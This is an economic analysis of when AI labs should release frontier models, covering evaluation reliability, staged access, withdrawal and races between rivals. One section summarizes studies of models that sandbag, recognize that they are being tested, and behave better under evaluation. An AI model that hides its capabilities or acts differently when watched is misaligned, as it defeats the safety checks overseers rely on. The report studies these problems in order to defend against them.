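The last row follows from what the lab should do when a model fails the evaluation. Since an unsafe release loses five times what a safe one gains, the lab comes out ahead on average by releasing any model whose chance of being unsafe is below one in six. With 5 percent false alarms, a model that fails has a 39 percent chance of being unsafe, so the lab should hold it back. With 20 percent false alarms, more safe models fail and the chance drops to 14 percent, so a lab maximizing this payoff would release the model anyway. Releasing a failed model and holding it back have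 the same expected payoff when the false-alarm rate is about 15.8 percent.

At any higher rate, the lab would make the same decision whether the model passed or failed, so it shouldn't wait for the result. A lab that starts out more confident that its model is safe reaches this point at a lower rate. If it is 99 percent sure, even the test with 5 percent false alarms cannot change its decision. Releasing the model would still be risky, since one in seven of the models that failed the less accurate test would be unsafe. A lab in this position needs a more accurate test, or a second one for models that fail the first.

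### How reliable are pre-release evaluations?

The 40 percent figure is an assumption. To measure a false-pass rate, evaluators need models they already know to be unsafe, and few such models exist for the most serious dangers. Researchers have instead tested parts of the problem.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes an exercise in which one team trained several models, some of which deliberately hid their abilities in tests. A second team could not reliably identify which ones were doing this. Training a model on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. The method therefore made a deceptive model less likely to pass, at the risk of flagging more honest ones.

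A model can also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

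A model's awareness that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if it changes the model's behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

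The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

In the example, if half of the unsafe models that the test would otherwise catch recognized the test and behaved well, the false-pass rate would rise from 40 to 70 percent. With λ at 1, the longest worthwhile wait would fall from 45 days to 13. If the false-pass rate were above 81 percent, no wait would be worthwhile.

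The size of this problem depends on what the evaluators are testing. A model that recognizes a test of whether it would deceive its users can pass by behaving honestly until the test ends. To pass a test of whether it could help someone make a pathogen, a capable model would have to hide what it knows, and evaluators can retrain it to reveal that knowledge, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before publishing the weights. I therefore expect false passes to be more common in tests of behavior than in well-run tests of capability, although none of these studies measures the difference.

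### Learning a little at a time

Some information arrives gradually rather than as a single result. A firm may not know how fast its project's value is growing, and can learn the growth rate only by watching that value change. This is Bayesian learning: the firm starts with a probability for each possible growth rate and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. Bernanke illustrates the process with an urn of marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of the chance of a good outcome. Each good observation adds a white marble, and each bad one adds a black marble. If the urn contains 19 white marbles and 1 black one, a single bad observation lowers the estimate from 95 percent to 90 percent. If it contains 190 white and 10 black, the same observation lowers the estimate by only half a percentage point.

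*Investment timing under incomplete information* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2005) applied this idea to a project whose value anyone can observe but whose growth rate is unknown. It proved that the firm should invest when the project's value reaches a threshold that depends on the firm's current belief about growth. This threshold never falls as the firm becomes more confident of fast growth. The belief depends on how the value has changed in the past, so two firms whose projects are worth the same today might correctly make different decisions. The paper also concluded that a firm always does better with an uncertain growth rate than with a known rate equal to the average, and that this uncertainty always delays investment.

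Klein (2009), in *Comment on Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information*, solved the problem by another method and gave a numerical example in which neither of those last two conclusions holds. He separated the effect of uncertainty itself from that of learning and showed that the conclusions hold only if learning has the larger effect. Villeneuve, Mariotti and Décamps acknowledged in an erratum that the proof of one of their theorems contained a mistake. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that an unknown growth rate is a reason to wait.

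Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, studied a project that pays a continuing stream of profits, so the unknown growth rate also affects what the firm earns after investing. They proved that the investment threshold, measured in current profit, falls as the firm becomes more confident of fast growth.

This seems to contradict Décamps and colleagues because the two papers use different measures of the threshold. In one of Gierens and Neumann's examples, the project costs 100, the discount rate is 5 percent and σ is 10 percent. If profits are certain to grow by 3 percent a year, the firm should invest when they reach 5.8 a year. If they are certain to shrink by 15 percent a year, it should wait until they reach 20.7. The present values of all future profits at those thresholds are 288 and 103. Faster growth makes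 each dollar of current profit worth more, and also makes it worth waiting for a higher total value.

Gierens and Neumann also calculated what a firm would gain from learning the true growth rate immediately. In all their numerical examples, this gain was less than 10 percent of the investment cost.

For a frontier model, this kind of learning is probably too slow to matter. A lab might think its model's value is equally likely to be growing by 50 percent a year or not growing at all. If it is growing and σ is 40 percent, four months of observation will typically raise the lab's confidence in that growth from 50 percent to only 56 percent. With λ at 3, four months is also the average time until something supersedes the model.

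Safety testers can learn gradually but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. Instead of a single evaluation, a lab might use a red team, which tries to make the model misbehave. Suppose the team reports no false flaws and takes a month on average to find a real one. With the original payoffs and λ at 1, the lab should release after about 35 days without a discovery. By then, the chance that the model is unsafe has fallen from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. This plan is worth $78 million, against $70 million for releasing at once. Almost a third of unsafe models would still get through, because a longer search would cost the lab more in lost income than it would save. If the team needed more than about 118 days on average to find a flaw, the lab would do better not to search.

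### Waiting for information and waiting for repairs

Labs also delay releases to fix a model, for example by retraining it or adding filters. From outside, this can look the same as waiting for a test result. A test is valuable only if the lab is unsure whether the model is safe and would act on the result. Repairs can be valuable without that uncertainty, and they are most valuable when the lab already knows the model is unsafe, even though another test of the same model would then be worthless.

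The test is also somewhat more valuable if the lab can repair a model that fails it. Suppose 60 days of work would make a failed model safe 80 percent of the time, and the lab could tell whether the work had succeeded. With a perfect test and λ at 1, the longest worthwhile wait for the result rises from 101 days to 113. The increase is small because only one model in 20 needs the work.

A lab can also skip the test and strengthen the safeguards on every model. If 30 days of this work cut the chance of an unsafe release from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would be worth $85.9 million before subtracting its cost. That is almost as much as the $86.8 million from waiting 30 days for a perfect test, and much more than the $73.3 million from waiting that long for the test with 40 percent false passes and 5 percent false alarms. When evaluations are unreliable, a lab may gain more from a month of work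 on safeguards than from a month of waiting for a result.

After repairing a model, the lab needs a new evaluation, because the earlier result applies only to the unrepaired version. The new evaluation takes more time and may be less informative than the first, since a lab that trains a model until it passes may have taught it to recognize the test. Schoen and colleagues' results make this a realistic concern. Evaluators can reduce the risk by withholding some of their tests from the lab until the repairs are finished.

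The 101-day limit doesn't apply to repairs after a reliable fail. The limit comes from the income a lab loses by not releasing now, and a lab that wouldn't release the faulty model loses no income by holding it. Repairs are worth continuing as long as the expected gain from a repaired model exceeds the cost of the remaining work. Supersession still reduces that gain. With λ at 3, a model that needs 60 days of repairs has a 39 percent chance of becoming obsolete before they are done.

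## What if a lab can release in stages or withdraw a model?

A lab can often withdraw a hosted model and recover some of the cost, or start with a few partners and widen access later. Both possibilities weaken the case for waiting, but sometimes by surprisingly little.

### Getting part of the cost back

In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), the economists Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly studied a firm that can resell its equipment, but for less than it paid. Such a firm does best to buy equipment when the return is above one threshold, sell when it is below a second, lower threshold, and do nothing in between.

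A lab that can withdraw a model is in the same position. Suppose it pays $100 million up front to release a model and gets part of that back by withdrawing it. It can release the model again later by paying another $100 million. With a 10 percent discount rate, 40 percent volatility, no expected growth and no supersession, the thresholds are:

| Share of the cost recovered on withdrawal | Release when V is above | Withdraw when V is below |
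|---|---|---|
| 0% | $238 million | Never |
| 50% | $218 million | $25 million |
| 90% | $164 million | $58 million |
| 99% | $126 million | $80 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $100 million |

Being able to recover half the cost by withdrawing a model barely lowers the release threshold, because V would have to fall to $25 million before withdrawal made sense. Even if withdrawal lost only 1 percent of the cost, the lab should neither release nor withdraw while V is between $80 million and $126 million. If it switched every time V crossed $100 million, it would lose that 1 percent repeatedly.

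When models go out of date quickly, reversibility affects the threshold even less. With a supersession rate (λ) of 3, recovering 90 percent of the cost lowers the threshold only from $117 million to $114 million, assuming supersession also wipes out the recoverable amount.

Being able to withdraw a model matters much more to a lab that is waiting for a safety evaluation. In the previous section's example, an unsafe release would lose the lab $500 million, and the longest worthwhile wait for a perfect test was 101 days. Suppose the lab could release now, run the test anyway, and limit the loss to $200 million by withdrawing a model that failed. The longest worthwhile wait would then be 37 days. With λ at 3, it would fall from 36 days to 13. Withdrawal limits the loss only if the harm builds up gradually, and it achieves little once a single conversation has given someone the instructions for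 a pathogen.

### Four kinds of release

| Form of release | What the lab can still stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All access by its own staff | Research and newer models that staff have already built with it |
| Selected partners | Each partner's access | Results the partners already have |
| Hosted access for anyone | All customers' access | Copies trained on its outputs, and harm to users |
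| Published weights | Nothing | Every downloaded copy |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview moved through the first two forms in early 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the model as able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using it internally on February 24. Some partners already had it in March. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, access for defensive work. On June 2 it extended access to roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

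The following week Anthropic launched two newer models, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by cutting off every customer. Kahn (2026) reported shortly after midnight, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that it had done so. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, and access began to return the next day. Fable 5 came back gradually, while the government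 cleared Mythos 5 only for US organizations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

A developer can therefore switch off a hosted model within hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But with λ at 3 and a 10 percent discount rate, a 19-day interruption reduces a model's expected value by about 15 percent.

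The episode is weaker evidence that a lab would withdraw a model by choice, because Anthropic acted under a legal order and objected to it. The government was concerned about a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Customers also had only a few days to come to depend on the models, compared with more than a year for GPT-4o's users.

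The right to withdraw a model voluntarily makes releasing it more valuable, because the lab will use that right only when it helps. The risk that a government will order a withdrawal lowers the value of releasing, so a lab should subtract the expected loss from V.

### What a lab can learn only by going ahead

Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished two reasons why a firm may not know what a project will cost. The firm may not know how difficult the work is, which Pindyck called technical uncertainty, and it can find out only by doing the work. The firm may also not know what labor and materials will cost, but those prices change whether or not it is building.

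His first example is a project with a payoff of $2.80. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing the project. Otherwise, the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The expected total cost is $3, so the firm would reject the project under the ordinary rule. But the firm would learn nothing by waiting, and it can stop after the first phase, so starting has an expected gain of $1.40 (half of $2.80) minus $1, or 40 cents.

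In the second example, a project with a payoff of $3.20 costs $3 today. Next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability, and the interest rate is zero. Building now gains 20 cents. A firm that waits, and builds only if the cost falls, has an expected gain of 60 cents.

A lab will learn much about demand without releasing its model, so uncertainty about demand is like uncertainty about the price of materials. Uncertainty about how millions of strangers will misuse the model is closer to technical uncertainty. Pindyck noted that a firm can sometimes commission an engineering study before deciding whether to start or abandon a project. A safety evaluation serves the same purpose, so the case for learning from a limited release is strongest for problems that evaluations are likely to miss.

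Suppose the lab in the previous section's example, which is 95 percent sure its model is safe, gives the model to a few partners for 30 days. If the model is unsafe, it would cost the lab $20 million in that time, and the partners' use would have a 60 percent chance of exposing the problem. With λ at 1, this plan is worth about $77 million, compared with $70 million for a full release today. With λ at 3, it is worth $65 million, and to match a full release today, the partners would have to pay about a quarter of the income the lab loses by delaying full release.

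*Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives a similar condition for companies adopting AI. A pilot is better than waiting only if its lessons are expected to be worth more than it costs, and the paper warns that those lessons must carry over to full-scale use. This is a serious problem for a lab that hopes to learn about misuse by first releasing a model to large companies. Those companies have contracts and reputations to protect and do not use a model as criminals would, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about misuse after a public launch.

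Expert attackers are a better substitute, but they miss things too. Anthropic, two government bodies and several outside organizations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. They found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, though Anthropic warned that people would probably find one eventually. Within days of launch, the US government was acting on Amazon's narrower bypass.

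### Why a limited release can lengthen the wait

A limited release also gives the lab another option. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) analyzes an investor choosing between a small project and a large one, such as a gas plant and a nuclear plant. The large project costs more and earns more. An investor who starts with the small project can later switch to the large one by paying its full cost.

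Avinash Dixit argued in 1993 that the investor could value each project separately, wait until the project value reached the better option's threshold, and above it build whichever project had the higher net present value. Décamps and colleagues proved that this is wrong if the small project is ever worth choosing. At the value where the two projects are equally attractive, the investor should wait rather than build either.

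A small rise in value from that point would favor the large project, and a small fall would favor the small one, so the investor gains by waiting to see which happens. Over a short wait, this gain is proportional to the typical size of the movement, which grows with the square root of the time. The income lost by waiting is proportional to the time itself. Making the wait a hundred times shorter therefore cuts the lost income to a hundredth but the gain only to a tenth, so a short enough wait is always worthwhile.

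In an invented example, a full release costs $100 million and is worth V. A limited release costs $20 million and is worth 40 percent of V, and upgrading it costs another $100 million. V has a volatility of 40 percent and no expected growth, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

| Best decision | V with no supersession | V with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Below $119 million | Below $59 million |
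| Limited release | $119–161 million | $59–132 million |
| Wait again | $161–250 million | $132–139 million |
| Full release | Above $250 million | Above $139 million |
| Full release, if a limited one is impossible | Above $238 million | Above $117 million |

With no supersession, a lab whose model is worth $245 million would release it fully if that were the only kind of release available. If the lab can also make a limited release, waiting is better, because it can make that release if demand weakens. The lab might therefore wait at $245 million but make a limited release after the model's value has fallen to $161 million.

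For a frontier model, this extra delay is tiny. At λ = 3, a lab in the middle of the second waiting range would typically leave that range within two days, compared with nearly four months if there were no supersession. The larger effect at λ = 3 is that a lab whose model is worth between $117 million and $132 million makes a limited release instead of a full one.

### Patches, larger releases and silence

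In Buhai's model, a developer continues to choose between patches and pivots after its first release. The developer's technical and reputational position drifts at random, and each patch or pivot moves it to a fixed target. Only the developer observes this position. The public learns about it from the results the developer publishes, and the developer controls how often it publishes them.

In Buhai's solution, the developer patches when its position falls to a lower threshold and pivots when it rises to an upper one. It also announces short periods around each threshold during which it publishes no results. Buhai makes five predictions and explains how to test them, but has not tested them. One is that a developer will publish less just before a major release and then much more on release day. Another is that debt will not affect when it makes easily reversible patches.

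The weakest step is the choice between a patch and a pivot. Each has a fixed target that doesn't depend on where the developer starts, so the developer would always pick the one with the higher value after costs. It would use both only if those values were exactly equal, as Buhai's equations require. But he also assumes that the developer chooses the best possible target each time, which would make both targets equally valuable and lead the developer to always choose the cheaper patch. The model needs some limit on what a patch can achieve. It also assumes the silence just before customers adopt a product, instead of deriving it from the developer's full problem.

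If Buhai is right about silence, a quiet period before a launch is not a sign that an evaluation has gone badly.

### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing was meant to let software makers fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. *The Oracle's Gambit*, a GameSec conference paper by Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), examines how long such a head start should last. In the paper's setup, a lab gives a new model to a defender immediately and to an attacker W weeks later. Until then, the attacker uses the previous generation.

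The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on its AI model.

Their estimates for Mythos Preview imply that an attacker using it needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. If both have Mythos Preview, the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker limited to the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships first. In their theoretical model, giving both sides better AI at the same time leads to more attacks and leaves the defender little better off.

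For Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. When Landolt and colleagues varied their capability estimates at random, some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The 168-day figure is much less secure than the case for some head start. The researchers had no data on what delay costs a lab, so they tried a range of costs and chose one that made an intermediate head start best. At that cost, the best head start is only 84 days if there is one flaw to fix instead of two. The capability estimates came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. The researchers also assumed that the cost of delay rises by the same amount every week, whatever rivals release. With λ at 3, a lab that earned nothing from its partners would lose about three-quarters of its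 expected gain in 168 days.

The model also leaves out rival labs, so attackers cannot get a better AI model elsewhere during the head start. Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was comparable to Mythos. Mosk instead emphasizes a US government test of building working exploits, in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones and says GPT-5.5 was released within weeks of the Mythos announcement. If attackers can use those models, no single lab can guarantee a 168-day head start. It might last only about three months, or a few weeks if GPT-5.5 is capable enough.

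Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, also considers who pays for a breach. A bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one. Early access gives the bank time to find and repair flaws before the attacker can exploit them, and it has more reason to do so if it is liable for the harm.

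Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best. If the attacker expects the bank to repair flaws quickly, the attacker searches faster, and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. With a longer head start, the bank's liability should be at least as high as with a shorter one, because the bank can work while the attacker has no access. If delaying wider access is costly, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage access or release it immediately, depending on these costs. With better search tools, staged access is worthwhile in more cases, but the best head start is not necessarily longer.

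Gans derives these policy results for a bank whose initial exposure is small, an assumption that may not fit the largest software makers well. According to Mosk, Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month.

Mosk also found that after the launch, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. Firms with access repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 percent.

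The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell by more than half because disclosures more than doubled while the number exploited stayed the same. The results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. The evidence is also limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the repairs.

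### The case against holding models back

While a lab withholds a model from the public, the people who have access to it gain an advantage. Glasswing excluded firms in China and Russia, and R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* criticizes Glasswing for heavily favoring large, well-known companies. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that restricting access concentrates control over AI.

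*Beware delaying public deployment* argues more broadly that a lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. If the model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, the damage may begin during that internal use, long before any public release. Meanwhile, the public and most governments cannot see what the newest systems can do. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use, and concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it.

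One reply is that a lab can keep the restriction short and widen the group with access, as Anthropic did in June. According to the essay, though, sharing a model with selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release, such as wider awareness of what AI can do. An article in Lawfare criticizes both Anthropic's small group and OpenAI's broader tiers of access for lacking a plan to help the organizations that most need better defenses.

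A stronger reply is that immediate release also helps attackers. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that public release lets rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research, which it considers perhaps the greatest drawback of release. The disagreement is partly about which danger is more urgent. A short head start for defenders is easier to justify if attackers could cause great harm with the model in the next few months. But if the greater danger is what a lab does with a model that nobody else has, delaying only the public release leaves that danger in place, and exclusive use may even give the lab a commercial reason to prolong the delay.

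## Does a rival remove the value of waiting?

A rival usually lowers the value of waiting without removing it. The supersession rate (λ) already accounts for rivals that launch at random, but not for what economists call preemption, where a rival watches the lab and tries to launch just before it. The effect of preemption depends mainly on how much the second lab to launch can still earn.

### Why the first release comes when leading and following pay the same

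*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms choosing when to adopt a new technology whose adoption cost falls over time. The first firm to adopt is the leader, and the follower then adopts whenever suits it best. If the leader adopts early, the follower earns more because it can wait for a lower cost. Once the cost has fallen far enough, the leader earns more.

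Suppose both firms plan to adopt on a date when leading pays $10 million more than following. Either could gain by adopting a day earlier, and the other would respond by adopting a day before that. The firms stop moving earlier at the date when the two payoffs are equal, because before then each would rather let the other go first. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that preemption equalizes payoffs with two firms, but not in general with more.

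Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, give a worked example in which demand follows geometric Brownian motion (GBM). Investing costs 100, the discount rate is 5 percent, demand grows by 1.5 percent a year and volatility (σ) is 10 percent. For each unit of demand, a firm alone in the market earns 0.75 a year and two firms earn 0.5 each. The thresholds are:

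| Firm | Level of demand |
|---|---|
| Leader, if it only had to break even | 5.2 |
| Leader, with a rival that could preempt it | 6.26 |
| Firm with no rival | 8.21 |
| Follower | 12.32 |

The leader invests earlier than a firm with no rival would, but it still waits until past break-even. At 6.26 its expected gain is about 16 percent of the cost, and the follower's option to invest later is worth the same amount. After the leader invests, nobody can preempt the follower, so the follower waits for the full threshold multiple of 1.76.

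Doubling volatility to 20 percent raises the leader's threshold from 6.26 to about 8.3, so greater uncertainty still encourages waiting in this example. But Mason and Weeds found that preemption can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty on investment.

If the follower would earn nothing, the leader invests as soon as it breaks even and loses the whole value of waiting for better demand. For a frontier model, that value is small even without a rival. With λ at 3 and σ at 40 percent, a winner-takes-all race would lower the threshold for a $100 million release from $117 million to $100 million.

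Two labs may also finish their models when demand is already above the preemption point. At a demand of 8, leading is worth 39 and following 28, but investing at the same moment as the rival is worth only 14. Each firm wants to lead but doesn't know what the other will do. In Huisman and colleagues' solution, the firms choose at random, with a nearly 30 percent chance that both invest at once.

### When two rivals wait longer than one firm would

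Competition can also lengthen the wait. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, considers two firms that can each pay to start research toward the same patent. The patent's value follows GBM, and each active project has a constant chance of success per year. The firm that starts first can still lose the patent to its rival.

Once one firm starts, the other could lose the patent at any time. This has the same effect on the second firm as a higher supersession rate. Its option to wait loses value, so it starts sooner. The leader's head start may then be too short to justify paying the research cost early. If both firms foresee this, they may wait until the patent is worth more than a lone firm would require. They still use the same threshold multiple, but each has to allow for the chance that the other wins.

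Weeds found that the two firms are more likely to wait together when volatility is high and the head start is weak. She expected similar results if the patent's value sometimes jumped. The firms would do better if they cooperated fully, with one starting earlier and the other later.

Huisman and colleagues also analyze firms that already sell an older product, as most frontier labs do. In their example, the two firms do best by waiting together until demand reaches 24.63. If either fears preemption, the leader invests at about 7.0 and the follower at 15.4. At a demand of 7.0, each firm is worth about 54 if both wait and 32 if they race. Each would be worth 50 if neither ever invested, so the leader ends up worse off than if both had done nothing.

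Huisman and Kort (1999), in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, identified this possibility: a firm may correctly invest when the net present value is negative, because the alternative is to let its rival go first. They also described cases in which firms race when uncertainty is low but do better by waiting together when it is high. According to *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, joint adoption can even be the only equilibrium when demand is volatile enough. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no firm gains by deviating alone.)

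Weeds found that greater impatience, in the form of a higher discount rate, made joint waiting more likely, whereas *Coordination and Cooperation in Investment Timing with Externalities* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2011) found that it made coordination less likely.

In Weeds's model and in Huisman and colleagues' example, racing remains an equilibrium even where both firms would gain by waiting. If being first is valuable enough, racing is the only equilibrium. Two labs with similar models and loyal customers can therefore both wait more easily than two labs that each expect the winner to take the whole market.

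### When it is better to come second

A follower can learn from the leader's mistakes. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) studied two firms that receive unreliable signals about whether a project is good. Once one firm invests, both learn whether it is.

In an invented example, a release costs $100 million. If customers want the product, it brings in $250 million for the leader and $200 million for the follower. If they don't, it brings in nothing, and the follower saves its $100 million by staying out. Leading is better only if the chance of good demand is above two-thirds. At 60 percent, the expected gain is $50 million from leading and $60 million from following. Each firm then waits for the other to go first, which economists call a war of attrition.

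The same reasoning could apply to safety. If two labs' models share a weakness, the lab that waits may learn about it from the other lab's release without suffering the consequences itself. It learns less if the models have different flaws or if the harm takes months to appear.

The prospect of a better technology can also favor the firm that invests second. In Huisman and Kort's *Strategic investment in technological innovations* (2003), the outcomes range from preemption to a second-mover advantage. Huisman and colleagues explain the second-mover advantage with a model in which each firm can invest only once, so the leader is stuck with the older technology. That limit matters less for AI labs, which can release another model a few months later.

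### A rival launch during a safety evaluation

For the lab that was 95 percent sure its model was safe, waiting 30 days for a perfect test was worth $86.8 million with λ at 1, compared with $70 million for releasing immediately.

Suppose a particular rival might launch during those 30 days, and that coming second would halve the lab's gain from releasing a safe model. Waiting is still better unless the chance of that launch is above about 39 percent. With λ at 3, waiting is worth only $73.6 million before this risk is included, so a 10 percent chance is enough to make immediate release better. A lab should not count the same launch in both λ and this probability.

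The threat of preemption reduces what the lab can gain by waiting, but not the $500 million loss from an unsafe release. The lab that releases an unsafe model faces lawsuits and loses customers whatever its rival does. A disaster that would hurt both labs equally has a different effect.

### A race in which both sides bear the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy wins the prize, but both players suffer if the system is unsafe.

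V is the value of a safe system and I is the cost of deploying it. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

The probability that the system is safe, π, rises with research time, τ, according to π = 1 − e^(−ητ), where η is the learning rate. Tan calls this rate λ, but this report uses η to avoid confusion with the supersession rate. If η is 1 per year, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe after 2.3 years, and another eight months of research would halve the remaining risk.

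The expected cost of catastrophe, (1−π)D, appears in both payoffs. When Tan sets them equal to find the point at which a player would rather lead than follow, it cancels out. The three thresholds are:

- Preemption, where leading and following pay the same: I/[(1−2S)π]
- Break-even, where the leader's own payoff is zero: [I + (1−π)D]/[(1−S)π]
- Social optimum, where the two players' combined payoff is zero: [I + 2(1−π)D]/π

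If the deployment cost is 10, the chance of safety is 90 percent and the follower gets nothing, they are:

| Threshold | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Break-even | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Social optimum | 55.6 | 100 |

With D at 200, a player would deploy at any value between 11.1 and 33.3, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a catastrophe widens the range but does not change the preemption threshold. Tan concludes that greater danger does not deter either player.

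A player who believes its own system is safer has even more reason to hurry. Suppose each player puts its own chance of safety at 90 percent and its rival's at 85 percent. With D at 200, each believes that deploying first would reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 10. That covers the whole deployment cost, so the preemption threshold falls to zero. Both players can believe their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong.

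Tan assumes that V follows geometric Brownian motion, but neither volatility nor growth appears in the thresholds, so the thresholds would be the same if V made large jumps. He acknowledges that this assumption does not drive the results. The thresholds show when leading is better than following, but not whether either is better than both players waiting. Tan leaves the best time to deploy and the price of the option to wait for future research.

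### Does the cost of catastrophe really cancel out?

It cancels only if each player expects the other to deploy anyway. With V at 20 and D at 200, a player's payoffs are:

| | Rival will deploy if the player waits | Rival will also wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −12 | −12 |
| Wait | −20 | 0 or more |

A player who expects the rival to deploy should go first, because losing 12 is better than losing 20. But if the rival will wait, deploying turns a payoff of at least zero into a loss of 12. Mutual restraint is therefore also an equilibrium, and both players prefer it. This is true throughout the range from 11.1 to 33.3, which covers every case in which Tan's players would deploy at a loss.

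Each player's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to deploy. If neither would ever deploy after both had held back, waiting has an expected payoff of −20 times the chance that the rival deploys. A player should then go first only if that chance is above 60 percent. With D at 400, deploying first loses 32 and following loses 40, so the threshold rises to 80 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore discourages deployment, except when a player is certain that its rival will go ahead.

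Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence supports this reading. He assumes that a country that holds back in a nuclear standoff avoids the war, so its payoff is about zero. The threshold for a first strike then rises with the damage a war would do, and is 33.3 with the numbers above. The difference between the two cases comes entirely from what Tan assumes will happen to a player who waits.

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. According to Tan's summary, they found that cooperation becomes stable when the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage. In the example, the expected loss from catastrophe is 20 and the leader's expected gain before subtracting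 that loss is 8, so their condition holds.

Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is "the default". That may describe some races fairly, but it is an assumption about the rival and doesn't follow from the payoffs. A lab with a finished model can still wait if it has good reason to think its rival will too.

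Waiting may also be worth more than zero. With V still at 20, deployment becomes profitable once the chance of safety exceeds about 95.5 percent. If η is 1 per year, the players would reach that point after another nine and a half months of research. Counting this gain in the value of the option to wait would make restraint more attractive than it appears in the table.

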